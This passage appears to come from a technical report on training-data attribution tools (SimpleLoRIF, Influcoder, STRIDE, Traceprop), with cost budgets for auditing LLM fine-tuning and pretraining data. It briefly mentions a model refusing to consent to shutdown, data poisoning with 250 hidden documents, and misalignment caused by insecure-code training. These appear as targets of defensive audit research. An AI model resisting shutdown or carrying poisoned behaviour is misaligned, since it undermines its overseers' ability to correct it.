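SimpleLoRIF, the version that Reddy and colleagues used to filter Tulu 3, omits the curvature correction. They argue that ranking examples for removal doesn't require calibrated estimates of influence. A ranking doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but the GPT-2 results suggest that curvature can also change their order.

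It also stops the backward pass after the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. The forward pass still runs through every block. In a model with 28 blocks, the work falls from the equivalent of 3 forward passes to about $1+2\times\frac{4}{28}=1.29$, which would make it about 2.3 times as fast. Reddy and colleagues report a "91.53% speedup". This probably means nearly twice as fast rather than 92% less time, because the forward pass alone is a third of the original work.

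The last four blocks were chosen by testing how well the gradients predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little. An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and the test covered only one kind of data. If an early block learned to detect a cue, gradients from the last four may not show which training examples led it to do so.

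### Imitating the expensive method

Influcoder replaces most of the gradient computations with a small text encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. Kachler and colleagues compute gradient cosines between a few thousand training examples and queries, then train the encoder so that the cosines between its vectors rank the examples in the same order as the gradient cosines. Scoring a new example then takes one forward pass through the encoder.

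With a 68-million-parameter encoder, this was 35 times as fast as running LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter model under study, and 18 times as fast as running it on a smaller model from the same family. Including set-up, it overtook LoGra on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples.

In two searches for 66 toxic examples among roughly 10,000 chats, Influcoder scored 0.646 and 0.714, where 1 is a perfect ranking. LESS, the most accurate gradient method in the comparison, scored 0.659 and 0.758 but took about 13 and 10 times as long, even counting Influcoder's set-up time. Without the special training, Influcoder's encoder scored 0.544 and 0.554, so much of Influcoder's score comes from ordinary similarity between texts.

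The main risk for an auditor is unfamiliar data. In another experiment, the encoder's ranking correlated at 0.60 with the gradient ranking on the kind of data it was trained on, but at only 0.06 on general web text. An unknown fault may well lie in data unlike the encoder's training sample. Kachler and colleagues recommend ordinary gradient methods when the data could come from anywhere.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) approximate datamodels without retraining the model on each subset of the training data. For each of up to 1,000 subsets, they learn a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. They apply each adjustment to the query and record the change in loss, then solve for each training example's score by assuming that only a few examples matter. They report the highest linear datamodeling score on pretraining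 data, for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, and say the method is more than 12 times as fast as its strongest competitors.

The assumption that only a few examples matter is essential, because there are far fewer subsets than examples. If 50 of 11.4 million examples matter, the required number of subsets is on the order of $50\ln(11.4\text{ million}/50)\approx617$. The assumption may suit a query about a specific fact, but it seems less suitable for the model's refusal to consent to a shutdown, where Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over many passages.

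### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes the gradients and then discards them. Traceprop, Nautival's tool, compresses and stores them during training, along with the curvature statistics. This added 2.6% to fine-tuning time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The best competing tool, also run during training, added 10.7% and 27.0%.

Only someone who controls the training run can do this, so it helps a developer preparing for later audits more than an outside auditor. Nautival also showed that Traceprop matched the competing method's accuracy only on a small transformer. In a search for planted wrong labels, self-influence had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.79, no better than ranking examples by the length of their gradients. It makes sense to try rankings that need little computation before building a large store.

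### A budget for a million examples

Reddy and colleagues embedded all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, processing 257 examples per second, or about 32 per GPU. This took 8.1 GPU-hours, which would cost $33 at $4 per GPU-hour. Embedding the 43,469 unsafe responses used as queries adds less than half a GPU-hour.

Storage depends almost entirely on compression. The gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, one full gradient takes 1.2 gigabytes, and all 939,343 would take 1.1 petabytes. At the storage price above, that would cost about $25,000 a month. With rank-one factors, each layer needs 64 numbers. Assuming 28 linear layers (seven in each of the four blocks), the total is

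$$939{,}343\times28\times64\times2\text{ bytes}\approx3.4\text{ gigabytes},$$

which fits on a phone.

The computation took only an hour partly because a small model stood in for the ones under study, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. If compute grows in proportion to parameter count, using an 8-billion-parameter model itself would take about 108 GPU-hours, or $430, which is still affordable and probably worth paying when the behaviour is specific to one model. The filtered data did make larger models safer, but a stand-in can fail on subtler behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, Reddy and colleagues also tried, as stand-ins, Qwen coding models of different sizes that had never trained on the insecure code. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, separated insecure from secure examples with an AUC of 0.507, about chance. The best, with 14 billion, reached only 0.590.

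Checking the result by retraining takes more compute than the search. Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 2,297 steps of 128 sequences, up to 602 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one run of an 8-billion-parameter model needs about $2.9\times10^{19}$ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take 20 hours. Three runs on the filtered data and three with random examples removed would take 120 GPU-hours, about 15 times as many as computing the gradients.

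### Extending the estimate to pretraining

The largest training set that OLMoTrace searches has 3.2 billion documents. The next table applies the same speed and storage per example to it.

| | Tulu 3 | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 939,343 | 3.2 billion |
| Computing gradients with the small model | 8.1 GPU-hours | 27,700 GPU-hours |
| Price at $4 per GPU-hour | $33 | $111,000 |
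| Rank-one factors | 3.4 gigabytes | 11.5 terabytes |
| Full gradients | 1.1 petabytes | 3,800 petabytes |

A large company could afford the costs in the second column, but most outside auditors could not. The estimate is probably too low, because the documents average more than 1,400 tokens and are likely longer than the chat examples. It also assumes that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can stand in for a much larger one. LoGra's less compressed gradients would fill about 16 petabytes at the rate Choe and colleagues measured.

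Researchers therefore search a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million sentences, and in their tests of grammar they kept the proportion of relevant sentences the same as in the full corpus. They could do this because they knew which sentences were relevant, but an auditor usually doesn't know that.

Sampling works well for behaviour that many documents support, since some of them will be in the sample, but it works badly for rare causes. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 3.2 billion, a random sample of 5 million contains 0.4 of them on average and has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Nearest-neighbour search or a text index can cover the whole corpus with fewer computing resources, but both can miss causes that don't resemble the query.

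### The hours people spend reading

Computing budgets usually leave out the time it takes to read the results. Suppose an auditor runs 20 queries and reads the top 50 training examples for each, at two minutes per example. That takes 33 hours and, at $40 an hour, costs about $1,300, or 40 times as much as computing the gradients for Tulu 3. Heatmaps are quicker to look at, but 10,000 at five seconds each still take 14 hours.

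Reading everything that a filter removes is impractical. Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of Tulu 3, or about 188,000 examples, which would take one person a year and a half of full-time work to read at one minute each. They instead compared how often each word and pair of words occurred in the removed and the kept examples, separately for each part of the dataset. This comparison takes almost no computing, and it led them to notice the Python error messages. But in many parts of the dataset they found no clear pattern, and a shared style or slant would be hard to recognize from a list of words.

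A language model can also read the examples. Li and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the top result for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical or directly corresponding). For OLMo 3 7B, the average was 3.04 with LoRIF and 2.49 with LoGra, so a person reading either list would find many results with no obvious connection to the query. Ratings like these can help auditors decide what to read first, but auditors shouldn't use them to discard examples, because insecure code would probably get the lowest rating as an explanation for a misaligned answer even when training on it caused the answer.
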